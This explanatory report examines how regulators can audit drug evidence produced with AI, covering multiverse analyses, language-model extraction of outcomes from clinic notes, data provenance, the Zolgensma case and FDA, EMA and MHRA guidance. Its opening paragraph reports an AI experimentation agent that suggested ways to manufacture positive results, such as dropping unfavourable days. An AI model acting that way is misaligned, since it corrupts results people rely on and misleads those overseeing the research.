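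*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that a company's staff use to run experiments on its products. Staff wanted positive results, and in some sessions the agent suggested ways to get them, such as removing readings from unfavourable days. One person asked whether any seven-day period had a significant result. The company now audits completed sessions for such requests. A regulator could also ask for session records, though a sponsor could search for favourable results outside the recorded sessions.

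Some of this checking can be automated. *OmniScientist* (2026) describes an AI research system with checks written in ordinary code. In 36 runs, two-thirds of the rejections were for drafts that presented a non-significant result as a finding, and only one was for a number whose origin was doubtful.

### Running the full range of analyses

Cheap analysis also helps regulators. In a multiverse analysis, someone lists the defensible choices at each step of the analysis and runs every combination. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) used AI agents to do this for ten published management studies, at a median of $56 and 3.2 hours of agent time per paper. Doing the same for a drug submission would cost more, but a regulator could easily afford it.

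*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) applied the method to 324 papers. On average, 25% of the alternative analyses supported a paper's claim. Among the claims that the agents reproduced, support fell from 81% with the paper's own choices to 64% when the agents changed one choice and 47% when they changed three or more. According to the study, a low share does not make a claim false, because some alternatives are worse than the original and the agents often had to use different data.

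The overseer has to draw up the list of choices, because a sponsor could fill it with near-copies of its favourite analysis. Agents may also miss some choices. *AI “Errors”* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) used AI models to repeat an experiment that had involved 164 human teams, and found that the models concentrated on a narrow set of choices. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that even the same model with the same settings gave different results. It recommends many runs with models from at least two companies.

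Agreement across the whole range proves little if every analysis has the same fault, such as the unrecorded severity in the example of the useless drug. Holding back part of the data until the search is over has the same limitation. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) builds this safeguard into an agent's work. Testing on the held-back data exposes results that arose by luck, but it doesn't expose a biased control group, because the group is equally biased in both parts of the data.

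### An audit of an invented submission

A sponsor has treated 100 people with a rare kidney disease in a single-arm trial, and reports that 52 were in remission after six months. An AI agent assembled 200 external controls from three hospital registries and adjusted for age and kidney function. The controls' remission rate was 36%. The sponsor reports a 16-percentage-point benefit, a p-value of 0.008 and a confounding E-value of 2.2.

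The regulator writes down its tests before opening the results, because otherwise it could search for a reason to refuse, as a sponsor can for a reason to approve. It then asks which registries the sponsor considered. The sponsor had left out a fourth registry, with 100 patients and a remission rate of 48%, because that registry used an older definition of remission. The regulator applies the current definition to the original laboratory results and still gets 48%. Adding these patients raises the controls' remission rate to 40%.

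Next, the regulator has its own agent run the analysis with 48 combinations of defensible choices about weighting, follow-up, missing data, the definition of remission and the fourth registry. Thirteen significantly favour the drug. The sponsor's 16-point benefit is the second largest of the 48, so it is clearly not typical, but this does not prove that the sponsor searched for a favourable result.

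As a negative control, the regulator uses hospital admissions in the six months before treatment, which the drug could not have affected. The admission rate was 12% among the trial's patients and 22% among the controls, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Adjusting for these admissions brings the controls' remission rate to 43%. The regulator can't then use admissions as a check again, and the adjustment may not have accounted for everything that made the trial's patients healthier.

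Eight treated patients missed the six-month visit. The sponsor used their last available results and counted five of them as in remission. Of the 92 who attended, 47 were in remission. At that rate, about four of the eight would be in remission, so the regulator uses four.

Finally, it calibrates the revised method against an old randomised trial in the same disease. That trial's placebo group of 150 had a remission rate of 45%, while matching controls from the registries have a rate of 41%. The regulator therefore adds four points to the controls' rate and widens the interval, since one trial gives only a rough idea of the bias. (Calibrating the sponsor's original method instead would have counted part of the same bias twice.)

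| Stage of the audit | Treated | Controls | Benefit in points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 52% | 36% | 16 | 4 to 28 |
| Fourth registry included | 52% | 40% | 12 | 1 to 23 |
| Adjusted for earlier admissions | 52% | 43% | 9 | −2 to 20 |
| Four of the eight missing patients in remission | 51% | 43% | 8 | −3 to 19 |
| Corrected by calibration | 51% | 47% | 4 | −11 to 19 |

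The confounding E-value for the end of the interval closer to zero is now 1, so a regulator can explain the result without a hidden confounder. The sponsor can dispute the individual corrections, especially the last, but the interval already includes zero two steps earlier. The drug may still work, since the data are also compatible with a benefit of 19 points. If the sponsor believes its figure of 16 points, a randomised trial with about 150 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of confirming it.

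## Provenance and reproducibility

In the audit of the kidney drug, the regulator accepted most of the registries' entries without checking them. If an AI model had misread the patients' records, or if somebody had invented the patients, the regulator would have been adjusting bad numbers. To detect either problem, it needs the data's provenance, the documented path from the original record to the submitted number, including every person, program and model version involved. Provenance is separate from reproducibility, which means that someone else can get the same result from the same data and methods.

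Provenance and reproducibility can each exist without the other. If a fraudster types 400 invented patients into a spreadsheet and hands over the file and the analysis code, anyone who runs the code will get exactly the same result. A sponsor may also document every step of an honest analysis in which a commercial language model read the patients' notes. If the vendor later withdraws that version of the model, a regulator who repeats the steps with its successor may get a different answer.

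### From a clinic note to a submitted number

Suppose a sponsor tests a cancer drug in a single-arm trial of 400 patients and takes 400 controls from hospital records. The outcome is progression (growth of the cancer) within six months. On 14 May one control's doctor writes that a tumour looks "a bit bigger" on a scan from 9 May. The table shows how that note reaches the submission.

| Step | What happens | What the sponsor should keep |
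|---|---|---|
| Clinic note | The doctor describes the scan | The original note, its author and date, and any later edits |
| Export | The hospital copies its notes into a research database | The database version, the date of the copy and the rule for choosing patients |
| Extraction | A language model turns the note into "progression, 14 May" | The full prompt, the exact model version and settings, the date of the run, the answer, and the sentence it rests on |
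| Human correction | A reviewer accepts or changes the answer | Both values, the reviewer's name, the date and the reason |
| Cleaning | A program replaces 14 May with the date of the scan | The code, and a list of the values it changed and the patients it removed |
| Modelling | Another program compares the two groups | The code, the software versions and the version of the protocol |
| Submission | The patient is one of 188 controls with progression, or 47% | A link from the 47% to the run that produced it, and any earlier values |

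In the trial, radiologists counted a tumour as growing only if its diameter had increased by at least a fifth. A tumour described as "a bit bigger" may have grown less than that, and a reviewer can check only by tracing the 47% figure back to the note.

The prompt matters as much as the model. One prompt might tell the model to mark progression if the note suggests any growth, while another might tell it to do so only if the doctor says the cancer has progressed. Both look reasonable in a submission, but they lead the model to classify this patient differently. Human correction can also bias the result. If reviewers recheck only the controls the model marked as free of progression, they will find the cases it missed but none of the ones it wrongly flagged.

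The FDA already asks for some of this provenance information. Its draft guidance for drugs, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), recommends that the data used to develop AI models be accurate, complete and traceable. Its more detailed guidance for medical devices, *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (2025), says sponsors should name the version of each data source and the date they extracted the data. If machine learning defines a variable, they should describe how they trained and tested the model.

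The device guidance leaves two gaps. Sponsors should document how they extracted and processed the data, but the FDA recommends that they keep most of these records ready for inspection instead of submitting them, so reviewers will see them only if they ask. The records also start at what the agency calls the "first instance" of data available to the sponsor. If a sponsor buys a table that a data company made from the notes using AI, that table is the first instance. The FDA wants sponsors to learn as much as they can about the earlier steps, but the sponsor's own records may still not cover the step most likely to go wrong.

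### When an AI reads only the controls

Suppose the drug has no effect and the true rate of progression is 40% in both groups. The trial's radiologists correctly count 160 progressions among their 400 patients. Among the 400 controls, the language model identifies 95% of the patients whose cancer progressed, or 152 of 160. It also wrongly flags 15% of the others, or 36 of 240, because of notes like "a bit bigger". It therefore counts 188 controls, or 47%, as having progressed, so the drug appears to prevent progression in seven of every 100 patients (p = 0.046). About half of such trials would show a statistically significant benefit from a drug that has none.

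The model classifies 89% of the controls correctly, but a less accurate model could do less harm. A model that identified only 80% of the true cases and flagged 13.3% of the others would miss 32 patients and wrongly flag 32. It would classify only 84% of the controls correctly, but its errors would cancel out and give the correct rate of 40%. In its device guidance, FDA calls minimising misclassification a critical part of defining a variable. A regulator should also ask which kind of error is more common, because a sponsor can choose a prompt that minimises the total number of errors while leaving an imbalance that favours the sponsor.

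If the regulator knows both error rates, it can undo the damage. Write p for the true rate, s for the share of true cases the model catches and f for the share of non-cases it flags. The model then reports sp + f(1 − p), so

p = (reported rate − f) / (s − f) = (0.47 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15) = 0.40.

But someone has to read notes to learn s and f. Here, people could read all 400. With 10,000 controls, they would have to take a random sample, and 200 notes would give a bias estimate of about seven points, plus or minus four and a half. Narrowing that margin to two points would take about 1,000 notes. The readers should not see the model's answers, which could sway them in doubtful cases. Published error rates from another hospital are a poor substitute, because doctors there may write differently.

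Another remedy is to have the same model read both groups' notes. If it makes the same errors in both, each group shows 47% and the false benefit disappears. A real benefit would look smaller than it is. A drug that truly cut progression from 40% to 30%, for example, would appear to cut it from 47% to 39%. That error at least disadvantages the sponsor. But trial staff write fuller and more standardised notes than busy clinics do, so the model's error rates will probably still differ between the groups. The regulator should therefore check a sample from each.

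### The Zolgensma mice

The best-documented recent failure of provenance in a drug application involved no AI. It concerned Zolgensma, a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy whose clinical results have held up well. Its developer AveXis, which Novartis bought in 2018, had tested the potency of early batches on mice with a similar disease, which die after about 15 days if untreated. AveXis' *Initial Response to the Form FDA 483* (2019), the company's reply to an FDA inspection, describes how staff recorded and processed the data. They wrote each mouse's details by hand on a card attached to its cage and copied them onto a data sheet. They then calculated how long the typical mouse in each group survived and expressed the batch's potency as a percentage of a reference batch's.

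In March 2019 an employee alleged that two senior AveXis executives had altered some of the raw data, mainly the dates on which mice had died, or told others to do so. Investigators spent more than 2,000 hours comparing handwritten and electronic records with the entries on hundreds of spreadsheets, and found multiple discrepancies. AveXis dismissed both executives, who had denied the allegations. The FDA approved the therapy on 24 May, ten weeks after AveXis learned of the allegations, and AveXis told the agency about them on 28 June.

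Recalculating the potency figures from the spreadsheets would not have exposed this, because the arithmetic was not the problem. The investigators had to compare the spreadsheets with the cards, which still existed. They knew to look because an employee had spoken up. If a sponsor keeps a language model's answers but loses access to the notes, it cannot check the answers against them.

The laboratory's records also made it hard to tell dishonesty from carelessness. FDA (2019) lists what its inspectors found:

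- In an earlier internal inquiry into a different batch, most of the wrong survival times were off by one day, which the company blamed on unclear instructions. Four were off by between two and 19 days, and nobody had documented a further investigation of those.
- Three pages of a four-page form carried a time stamp from 5 January 2018, and the other page carried one from the day before.
- An employee had accepted some raw results by word of mouth.
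- For a later test, the date of death depended partly on weight loss, but staff did not weigh the mice every day and the balance kept no audit trail.

According to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Decides Against Zolgensma Data Integrity Penalties As Novartis Bureaucratizes AveXis*, a trade press report, the errors in survival times might have made one batch look more potent than it was. AveXis maintains that correcting the data did not change any passing result to a failing one. That is the company's account, but the FDA agreed that the problem affected only a small part of the product testing.

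In its *Statement on data accuracy issues with recently approved gene therapy*, the FDA raised the possibility of civil or criminal penalties, but it closed the case in March 2020 without regulatory action. Brennan (2020), in *FDA Closes Zolgensma Data Manipulation Case Without Any Regulatory Action*, cites an internal FDA memo concluding that earlier disclosure of the manipulation would have delayed the approval but not prevented it. But a delay costs a company money, and Brennan warned that others might now expect to escape punishment if they disclose such a problem only after approval.

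### When did the sponsor see the outcomes?

A sponsor that says it prespecified its analysis is claiming that it planned the analysis before seeing the results. In the device guidance, FDA recommends that nobody drafting a protocol have access to the outcome results, and that sponsors record the date, time and reason for every later revision. FDA's *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023), also a draft, makes similar recommendations for drugs. The sponsor should choose the external control before the trial starts, list every data source it looked at and justify the ones it rejected. It should also keep audit trails of who opened the data and what analyses they ran.

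A time stamp from an outside party, such as a public registry, proves that a protocol existed by a certain date. A sponsor that wants to keep the protocol secret can instead deposit a hash, a short code calculated from the file. Altering a single character of the file changes the hash. Neither method proves what the protocol's writers already knew. A sponsor could also stamp ten protocols and later reveal only the one that worked, so the regulator should receive each protocol when the sponsor stamps it.

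Access logs can help show whether a sponsor saw the results before it fixed its analysis plan. Suppose the plan's time stamp is from 3 March, and the hospital's log shows that the sponsor's statistician looked up the controls' death rate on 20 February. Then the sponsor did not prespecify the analysis, even if it wrote otherwise on the cover page. If the log shows no such search, the regulator learns less, because the log covers only one copy of the data on one system. The statistician might have used another copy, asked a colleague or read a published paper about the same registry. A log that the sponsor keeps itself is weaker still, since the sponsor could edit it.

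Genuine dates can also fail to settle the matter, as with the revised plan that Capricor finished the day before unblinding. Withholding the outcomes from the sponsor is safer. In an example from the device guidance, generalised from a real submission, a sponsor compared patients in a single-arm study with controls from a registry, and the FDA reviewed how well the two groups matched before the sponsor analysed any outcomes. Language models make this separation harder, because a patient's severity and later decline may appear in the same notes. Staff who refine a prompt for severity by reading those notes will also learn how the patients fared. They could instead develop the prompt on notes from patients outside the study.

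### Rerunning, reanalysing and replicating

Rerunning means executing the sponsor's code on the sponsor's data. It takes little work and exposes missing files, undisclosed manual changes and miscopied figures. In an independent reanalysis, someone who has not seen the results writes new code from the protocol, which can also expose programming errors and vague descriptions in it. Replication repeats the study in different patients, so it can reveal a result that arose by chance or from a quirk of one database.

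Any of these can miss the misread notes. In the progression example, a rerun gives 47% again, and so does a reanalysis that starts from the table of extracted answers. A replication at another hospital, using the same model and prompt, could easily make much the same error. When a sponsor reports that outsiders have confirmed its analysis, the regulator should ask which file the outsiders started from.

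REPEAT is the largest test of independent reanalysis in this field. In *Reproducibility of real-world evidence studies using clinical practice data*, Wang, Sreedhara and colleagues (2022) tried to reproduce 150 studies of health records and insurance claims published between 2011 and mid-2017. They used the same American and British databases for the same years and followed each paper's methods without looking at its results. Where a paper left something out, they made an assumption and recorded it.

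Most reproduced results were close to the originals. The correlation between original and reproduced effects was 0.85. The median ratio of original to reproduced effect was 1.0, and half the ratios lay between 0.9 and 1.1. But the ratios ranged from 0.3 to 2.1, and the effect changed direction in 18% of the comparisons. In 16%, one version had a p-value of 0.01 or less and the other had one above 0.05.

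The 95% confidence intervals overlapped 86% of the time. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because confidence intervals account for chance differences in which patients end up in a study, and both teams were supposed to be studying the same patients. With complete descriptions and identical data, their results should have matched exactly.

Missing details explained much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues also checked how fully 250 papers described their methods, and only three required no guesses in any major category. One breast cancer study reported that 97% of patients had a score of zero for other illnesses, but the team got 12%. They got 74% when they assumed the score excluded breast cancer itself. A heart study did not make clear whether to count only a patient's main diagnosis in hospital or any diagnosis. The published hazard ratio was 0.6 times the reproduced one on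 the first reading and 1.4 times on the second, so perhaps neither reading was right.

Sometimes the data had changed. For a study of sedatives and death, both teams used the same database under the same licence, but the supplier had since revised its records for past years. The newer version included more old and sick patients and recorded more deaths, which raised the death rate by 13 to 16 per 100 patients per year. Papers rarely identified the version they had used. Asking the authors helped only partly, since 53% replied and many of those replies did not resolve the team's questions.

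REPEAT found no sign of systematic exaggeration in the original studies. The reproduced effect was closer to zero than the original about half the time, and whether funding came from industry or elsewhere made no clear difference to how well a study reproduced. These results do not rule out selective choice of analyses by sponsors, because an independent team can reproduce a hand-picked analysis as easily as any other. Wang and colleagues closely reproduced some badly designed studies, flaws included, because the original reports described them clearly.

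A regulator can also demand more detail than a journal prints. *HARmonized Protocol Template to Enhance Reproducibility of hypothesis evaluating real-world evidence studies* (Wang, Pottegård and colleagues, 2022) offers a standard form for the protocols of such studies, and FDA and EMA staff helped write it. For an exact rerun, the sponsor would also have to supply the dataset, the code and the software environment.

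### Models that vary, change or disappear

Ordinary statistical code gives the same answer each time if nobody changes the data or the software, but a language model may not. It calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks among the likely ones at random. Engineers can make it always pick the likeliest word, but when two words are almost equally likely, small rounding differences between computers can still change which one it picks.

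Suppose 40 of the 400 controls have borderline notes, and the model marks each as progression half the time. In any one run, the controls' progression rate will then typically differ from its average by about 0.8 percentage points. A sponsor that ran the extraction 20 times and kept the run with the highest control rate would gain about 1.5 points by luck. The protocol should therefore fix the number of runs, and the sponsor should keep them all. The sponsor could use the majority answer for each note, but repeated runs remove only the random part of the error. If the model wrongly reads "a bit bigger" as progression every time, more runs will not correct it.

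Vendors also update and retire their models, sometimes without changing the product name. Suppose a new version still catches 95% of true cases but flags only 5% of the others. The measured rate among controls drops from 47% to 41%, even though the patients are the same. The new version is better, but a sponsor that switches to it halfway through a study will have measured its early and late controls differently. The sponsor should reread all the notes with the new version and report both sets of answers. Otherwise, it could time the switch to change the result.

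When a model extracts data from notes, the best protection is to store its answer for every note. The regulator can then rerun all the later steps even if the model no longer exists, and people can compare the answers with the notes. The regulator does not need the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, which vendors usually keep secret. Reading them would not reveal whether the model had interpreted a particular note correctly.

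When a model predicts how a patient would have done without treatment, storing its answers is not enough. The patient's notes can't show whether the prediction is right, so the regulator has to test the model on other patients, which means somebody must still be able to run it. The sponsor could use a model with publicly available weights and keep a frozen copy, with a hash to prove that nobody has changed it. If the model is secret, the vendor could promise to keep that version running until the regulator has decided and for some years afterwards, or deposit a copy with a third party. A frozen model will fall behind newer ones, which is a real disadvantage in a trial that lasts several years, but its errors stay the same, so the regulator has to measure them only once.

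### The dispute over patient-level data

All these checks require access to records, and the FDA has recently reduced which records it asks for. Its 2017 device guidance described a need to verify individual source data, according to IQVIA's *FDA Updates Guidance on Real-World Evidence for Medical Devices* (2026). IQVIA sells health data and gains if regulators accept more of it. On 15 December 2025, the FDA announced that it would no longer always require identifiable data on individual patients in certain device submissions. It argued that the old requirement had made most large databases, including cancer registries, impractical to use.

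The announcement's title mentions both drugs and devices, but the agency said only that it intended to consider a similar change for drugs. In *Awash in Data?* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis interprets this as a sign of a broader shift. Officials explained at FDA's public briefing, *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (2026), that the device guidance took effect on 17 February 2026.

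The FDA's own figures weaken its case a little. Since 2016 it has authorised more than 250 devices with real-world evidence in their applications, so the old policy did not prevent many sponsors from using such evidence. The FDA replies that the rate for devices has levelled off, and that only 35 drugs, biologics and vaccines had such evidence in the same period.

The announcement also conflates two different concessions. Removing names and addresses from patients' records does little to limit a regulator's checks, because the regulator can still reweight the groups, move time zero or try other definitions. The guidance goes further and allows data sources that supply only totals. Sponsors should try to get patient-level data where it is accessible and, if they fail, explain how its absence affects the evidence, but the FDA will still consider the submission.

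In the progression example, a regulator with only the totals would see 47% against 40% and could test almost nothing. With a row for each patient, it could rerun the analysis, but the patient with the "bit bigger" tumour would still be recorded as having "progression", and the regulator would need the note to find the mistake. So for AI-extracted data, even the FDA's traditional demand for patient-level data might not be enough if the sponsor met it with a table of the model's answers.

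Privacy is a serious objection to sharing notes, which can mention relatives, employers and home towns even without the patient's name. Patients may not have consented, and the law may forbid sending their records abroad. But a regulator seldom needs its own copy. Its staff could read a random sample of notes at the hospital, or the hospital could run the regulator's code and return the results. The FDA also suggests that whoever holds the data might supply it to the agency without passing it to the sponsor. This works less well when the holder is a company that sells data to sponsors and would lose business if the regulator found faults in the data.

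Sponsors and vendors can also object that prompts, code and models are trade secrets. That is a weak reason to withhold them from a regulator that already handles confidential information, though a good reason to keep them from competitors. AveXis marked its reply to the inspectors as containing trade secrets, and the FDA read the whole document and published a redacted copy. A vendor that fears leaks could let the regulator query its model on a secure system without handing over the weights.

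The access a regulator demands should depend on what the evidence is for. Totals from a national registry may be enough to show how common a side effect is, particularly if the registry produced them without the sponsor's involvement. Totals are not enough when the sponsor chose the patients, an AI measured their outcomes, and a comparison of those outcomes is the main evidence that a drug works.

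If a regulator does not check the data behind a submission, outside researchers are unlikely to make up for it. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* describes an attempt to reanalyse a random sample of 62 main studies behind medicines that the European Union approved from 2017 to 2019. The researchers asked for the patient-level data and received it for ten studies.

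## What regulators now require and how they decide

The closest thing the FDA has to a rulebook for AI-generated evidence is its draft guidance of January 2025, which is not binding. In it, FDA sets out seven steps by which a sponsor can show that a model's output deserves trust for one particular purpose:

1. Define the question that the model will help answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the specific role the model's output plays in answering that question.
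3. Assess the model's risk.
4. Write a plan for showing that the output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for that use.

Risk combines influence (how much the answer depends on the model compared with the other evidence) and consequence (how much harm a wrong answer could do). The higher the risk, the more the sponsor has to show.

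The agency's main example is a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants to use a model to predict each person's risk from laboratory values and other characteristics, and to send home those predicted to be at low risk. The model's prediction alone would determine who goes home, so its influence is high. Someone wrongly sent home could die, so the consequence of an error is also high, and the model gets the highest risk rating.

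The FDA's example stops at the rating, but the later steps depend on it, as a hypothetical trial illustrates. Suppose 20 of 1,000 participants would have the reaction. A model that sends everyone home is correct for 98% of them but leaves all 20 without care. A model that sends 700 home and keeps 19 of the 20 in hospital is correct for only 72%, but it is far safer because it misses just one reaction. Overall accuracy therefore hardly matters here, and the sponsor's plan should set a limit on missed reactions.

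A sponsor can lower the risk by relying on the model less. In the FDA's other example, an AI system checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. A wrong fill could lead to medication errors, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch separately, so the model's influence is low and its risk is medium. Having a doctor review each decision to send someone home would similarly lower the risk, although the FDA would then want the sponsor to test the doctor and the model together.

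If the model falls short at step 7, the sponsor can add other evidence, test the model more rigorously or give it more data, introduce safeguards, try a different kind of model, or revise or abandon the use. The draft does not cover drug discovery, nor does it cover AI that only drafts documents or saves staff time, provided this does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results.

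### The seven steps and an AI-built control group

In the single-arm cancer trial described earlier, a language model read the notes of 400 hospital controls to identify whose cancer had progressed. The regulator must decide whether the drug slows progression. The model supplies every outcome in the control group, so its influence is high. A wrong answer could put a useless drug on sale, so the consequence is also high. This model gets the same rating as the model used to decide which participants go home.

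But the sponsor's interest differs between the two cases. Sending a participant home saves the sponsor a little money, but a death at home could end the programme. When a model wrongly marks controls as having progressed, the drug looks better and the sponsor gains. Neither influence nor consequence accounts for this difference. FDA defines algorithmic bias as systematic error from limited training data or mistaken assumptions, which covers honest errors but not selective choice.

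The steps would still catch many problems. The sponsor should explain who decided what counted as progression, test the model on independent data, and give a margin of error for every measure of performance. A reviewer who knew both of the model's error rates could work out how far it had inflated the controls' progression rate. The model's overall accuracy would not be enough to work this out, and the draft does not specify which measures to report.

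The sponsor also proposes the question, which gives it a way to lower the rating. If the question is "Does this note record progression?", a wrong answer affects one patient, so the consequence looks small. A sponsor could also use one model to select the controls, another to read their notes and a third to fill in missing values, then describe each as a minor contributor. The regulator should insist that the sponsor use the question the regulator has to decide, and it should rate the chain of models as a whole. The FDA has a chance to do this early, because it strongly encourages sponsors to discuss the rating and the plan before carrying out the plan.

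Another weakness is that the sponsor may be able to keep the final credibility report in its own files until the FDA asks for it. That is reasonable for a low-risk model, but the report should be included in the submission when the model supplies a whole control group.

### Where the AI guidance stands

The draft was still a draft in June 2026, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, the drug centre's web page on the subject. The following month the centre added four topics, AI among them, to the list of guidance it planned to issue in 2026, as RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* reported. By then the agency had lost its commissioner, its chief AI officer and its acting chief information officer. The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority. But Tala Fakhouri, whom the 2025 draft names as the drug centre's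 contact, said it was unclear who now led the agency-wide work, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*

In January 2026 the FDA and the EMA jointly published ten principles of good AI practice in drug development, which companies "can consider". They include a clear context of use, data governance, performance testing in proportion to risk, and maintenance over a model's lifetime. The principles largely restate the 2025 draft in more general terms. In a 2024 paper, the EMA was more specific on the most important point here. It expects sponsors to finalize their models and data processing before unblinding a late-stage trial, which limits their ability to adjust a model once they know which answer they need.

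Anyone looking for newer American documents also has to search for a different term. Under an executive order of September 2026, federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as FDA (2026) explains. The change applies to all of FDA's official correspondence and policy documents, according to RAPS's *FDA to refer to AI as ‘super intelligence’ going forward*. The technology is the same, but the early counts of AI in submissions came from searching for the old term, so a count that missed the new one could show a false decline.

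### Clearing a tool once

A regulator can qualify a tool that many sponsors want to use. The regulator examines the tool for a stated context of use, and any sponsor can then use it for that purpose without showing again that it works. The EMA qualified AIM-NASH in March 2025, and the FDA did so in December 2025. It was the first AI tool that either agency had qualified for use in drug trials.

PathAI's tool AIM-NASH scores liver biopsies in trials for MASH, a disease in which fat in the liver leads to inflammation and scarring. Pathologists often disagree about these biopsies, so trials have tended to use several readers. With AIM-NASH, one pathologist reviews the slide alongside the tool's scores, accepts or rejects those scores, and remains responsible for the result.

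Qualification weakens the sponsor's influence over the measurement. PathAI finalized the tool before any sponsor had results to protect, so a sponsor cannot adjust it to suit one drug. PathAI has an interest in pleasing its customers, but it gains little from making any one of their drugs look good. However, a fault in a widely used tool would affect every trial that relied on it.

The context of use also limits the damage a fault can do. If the same tool reads every biopsy in a blinded, randomised trial, it should make the same kinds of error in both groups. But if a sponsor used it in a single-arm trial and compared the patients with old controls whose biopsies people had read, a tool that tended to score scarring slightly lower than people do would show a benefit where there was none, and its qualification would not prevent this.

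Language models might do a similar job. Many trials have an adjudication committee, a group of doctors who read each case file without knowing the patient's treatment and decide whether, say, a chest pain was a heart attack. The FDA lists AI that adjudicates outcomes among the tools a developer can ask the agency to qualify. A language model might replace the committee, act as one of its readers, or pick out the files that the doctors should see. It would have the most influence if it replaced the committee, but using it to pick out files calls for almost as much caution, because the doctors would never see the events it missed.

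Deleting the drug's name is not enough to keep a language model blind to treatment. A patient's file may still mention a typical side effect or an unusual blood test, and the models in Koyun's test could pick up such hints. A regulator could check an AI adjudicator by asking it to guess each patient's treatment. If the adjudicator does better than chance, the sponsor would have to show that this knowledge does not sway the adjudicator's decisions.

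An AI adjudicator's errors can favour the sponsor even when it is perfectly blind. Suppose a drug raises the number of heart attacks from 80 to 100 in groups of 1,000, an increase of 25%. The adjudicator misses a tenth of the real heart attacks in both groups and wrongly counts 5% of the other patients as having had one. The trial would report about 118 heart attacks without the drug and 135 with it, an increase of only 14%. Such errors help a sponsor trying to show that its drug is safe, or no worse than a rival, so the regulator should demand higher accuracy in those cases.

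### The rules on external controls

Guidance on external controls is much older than guidance on AI. ICH E10, an international guideline that regulators and drug companies agreed in 2000, says the main limitation of externally controlled trials is their inability to control bias, which in many cases is reason enough to reject the design. It reserves external controls for diseases with a highly predictable course, and for treatments that there is strong reason to believe are better than the alternatives. It also calls for larger effects and more extreme statistical significance than a randomised trial would need. If the sponsor uses several control groups, E10 suggests that the drug should beat the one that fared best.

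The FDA's 2023 draft guidance on externally controlled trials says sponsors should choose another design when an external control has little chance of giving a credible answer, however rare the disease is. The FDA doubts that external controls suit drugs with modest effects, and it recommends against using them to show that a drug is no worse than another. It also warns that a more complicated analysis usually needs extra assumptions that nobody can substantiate, which is a useful answer to a sponsor that offers an elaborate model in place of better data.

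This draft addresses the sponsor's interest directly. The people who design the study and its analysis should not see the controls' data, except for checks such as whether the key variables are available. According to a footnote, the sponsor should also demonstrate that its final dataset "was not chosen to favor particular study results". The agency is especially wary of controls from a finished trial whose results are widely known, above all when those patients did unusually badly or well compared with previous experience.

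Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) issued its guideline on 8 December 2026. The agency prefers fully powered randomised trials and, when a sponsor uses outside data, favours keeping some controls inside the trial, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Favors In-Trial Controls in Real-World Data Trials*. Sponsors must justify their choice of data sources in the protocol and explain how they will examine possible biases.

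The draft of MHRA (2025) described the temptation to choose favorable controls more plainly than the FDA had. It said that a sponsor that picks its controls after the trial should show that the choice was not "result driven", meaning that it did not pick a dataset with poor results when one with better results existed for the same population. The draft also cautioned that a statistically significant result might not be enough to show that a drug works, and suggested repeating the comparison with two or more separate control groups. Agreement between them would make it less likely that the quirks of one registry explain the result, but would not rule out a fault they share.

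The British and American drafts on external controls differ mainly over timing. The FDA wants the control group settled before the trial starts, whereas the MHRA draft allowed a sponsor to add one later for a legitimate reason, such as a registry that did not exist when the trial began. Allowing this is fair to honest sponsors, but the regulator then has to work out which sponsors are honest. Clinical Leader (2025), a trade publication, called the British draft notably more progressive than the American one, but the contrast is easy to exaggerate. Although the MHRA did not rule out external controls in any general scenario, it said the results would need to be very convincing.

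The European Union is further behind. The European Medicines Agency has finished only a concept paper outlining a longer, planned paper on when external controls could provide main or supporting evidence, according to its *Development of a reflection paper on the use of external controls*.

| Document | Status | Safeguard against a self-interested choice |
|---|---|---|
| ICH E10 (2000) | In force | Choose the controls before comparing outcomes; beat the best of several groups |
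| FDA on external controls (2023) | Draft | Hide the controls' data from the designers; justify rejected sources; keep audit trails |
| MHRA on external controls | Final, December 2026 | Draft: show that the choice was not driven by results |
| EMA on external controls | Concept paper | Still to be written |
| FDA on AI (2025) | Draft | None specific to the sponsor's interest |
| FDA and EMA principles on AI (2026) | Voluntary | None specific to the sponsor's interest |

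The documents on external controls deal with the sponsor's choices, and those on AI deal mainly with how well the model performs. When a language model reads real patients' records, both kinds apply and together cover most of the problem. They cover less of it when the control group consists of synthetic patients, because the FDA's 2023 draft concentrates on data from real patients and the MHRA draft explicitly excluded simulated control groups. A sponsor could therefore generate 100 control groups, submit the most favourable, and satisfy the AI guidance on accuracy without breaking any specific recommendation about choosing controls. Until guidance covers this case, regulators could apply the footnote in the FDA's 2023 draft to generated patients too.

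### What a regulator can do with a doubtful comparison

Refusing is the simplest response, and it preserves the sponsor's incentive to run a better trial. But a small company may run out of money before it can run one, and then nobody will learn whether the drug works.

A regulator can instead treat the comparison as supporting context and base its decision on other evidence. This is hard because impressive supporting evidence can make officials more lenient about the rest. A good check is whether they would make the same decision without the comparison. If they would not, the comparison is main evidence and they should test it as such.

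Discounting means accepting the comparison but requiring a bigger effect. E10 takes this approach in principle, and Incerti and colleagues' calibration quantifies the discount. A fixed discount would be a mistake. If sponsors knew the regulator always subtracted five percentage points, those with several registries to choose from could look for one that inflated the effect by the same amount.

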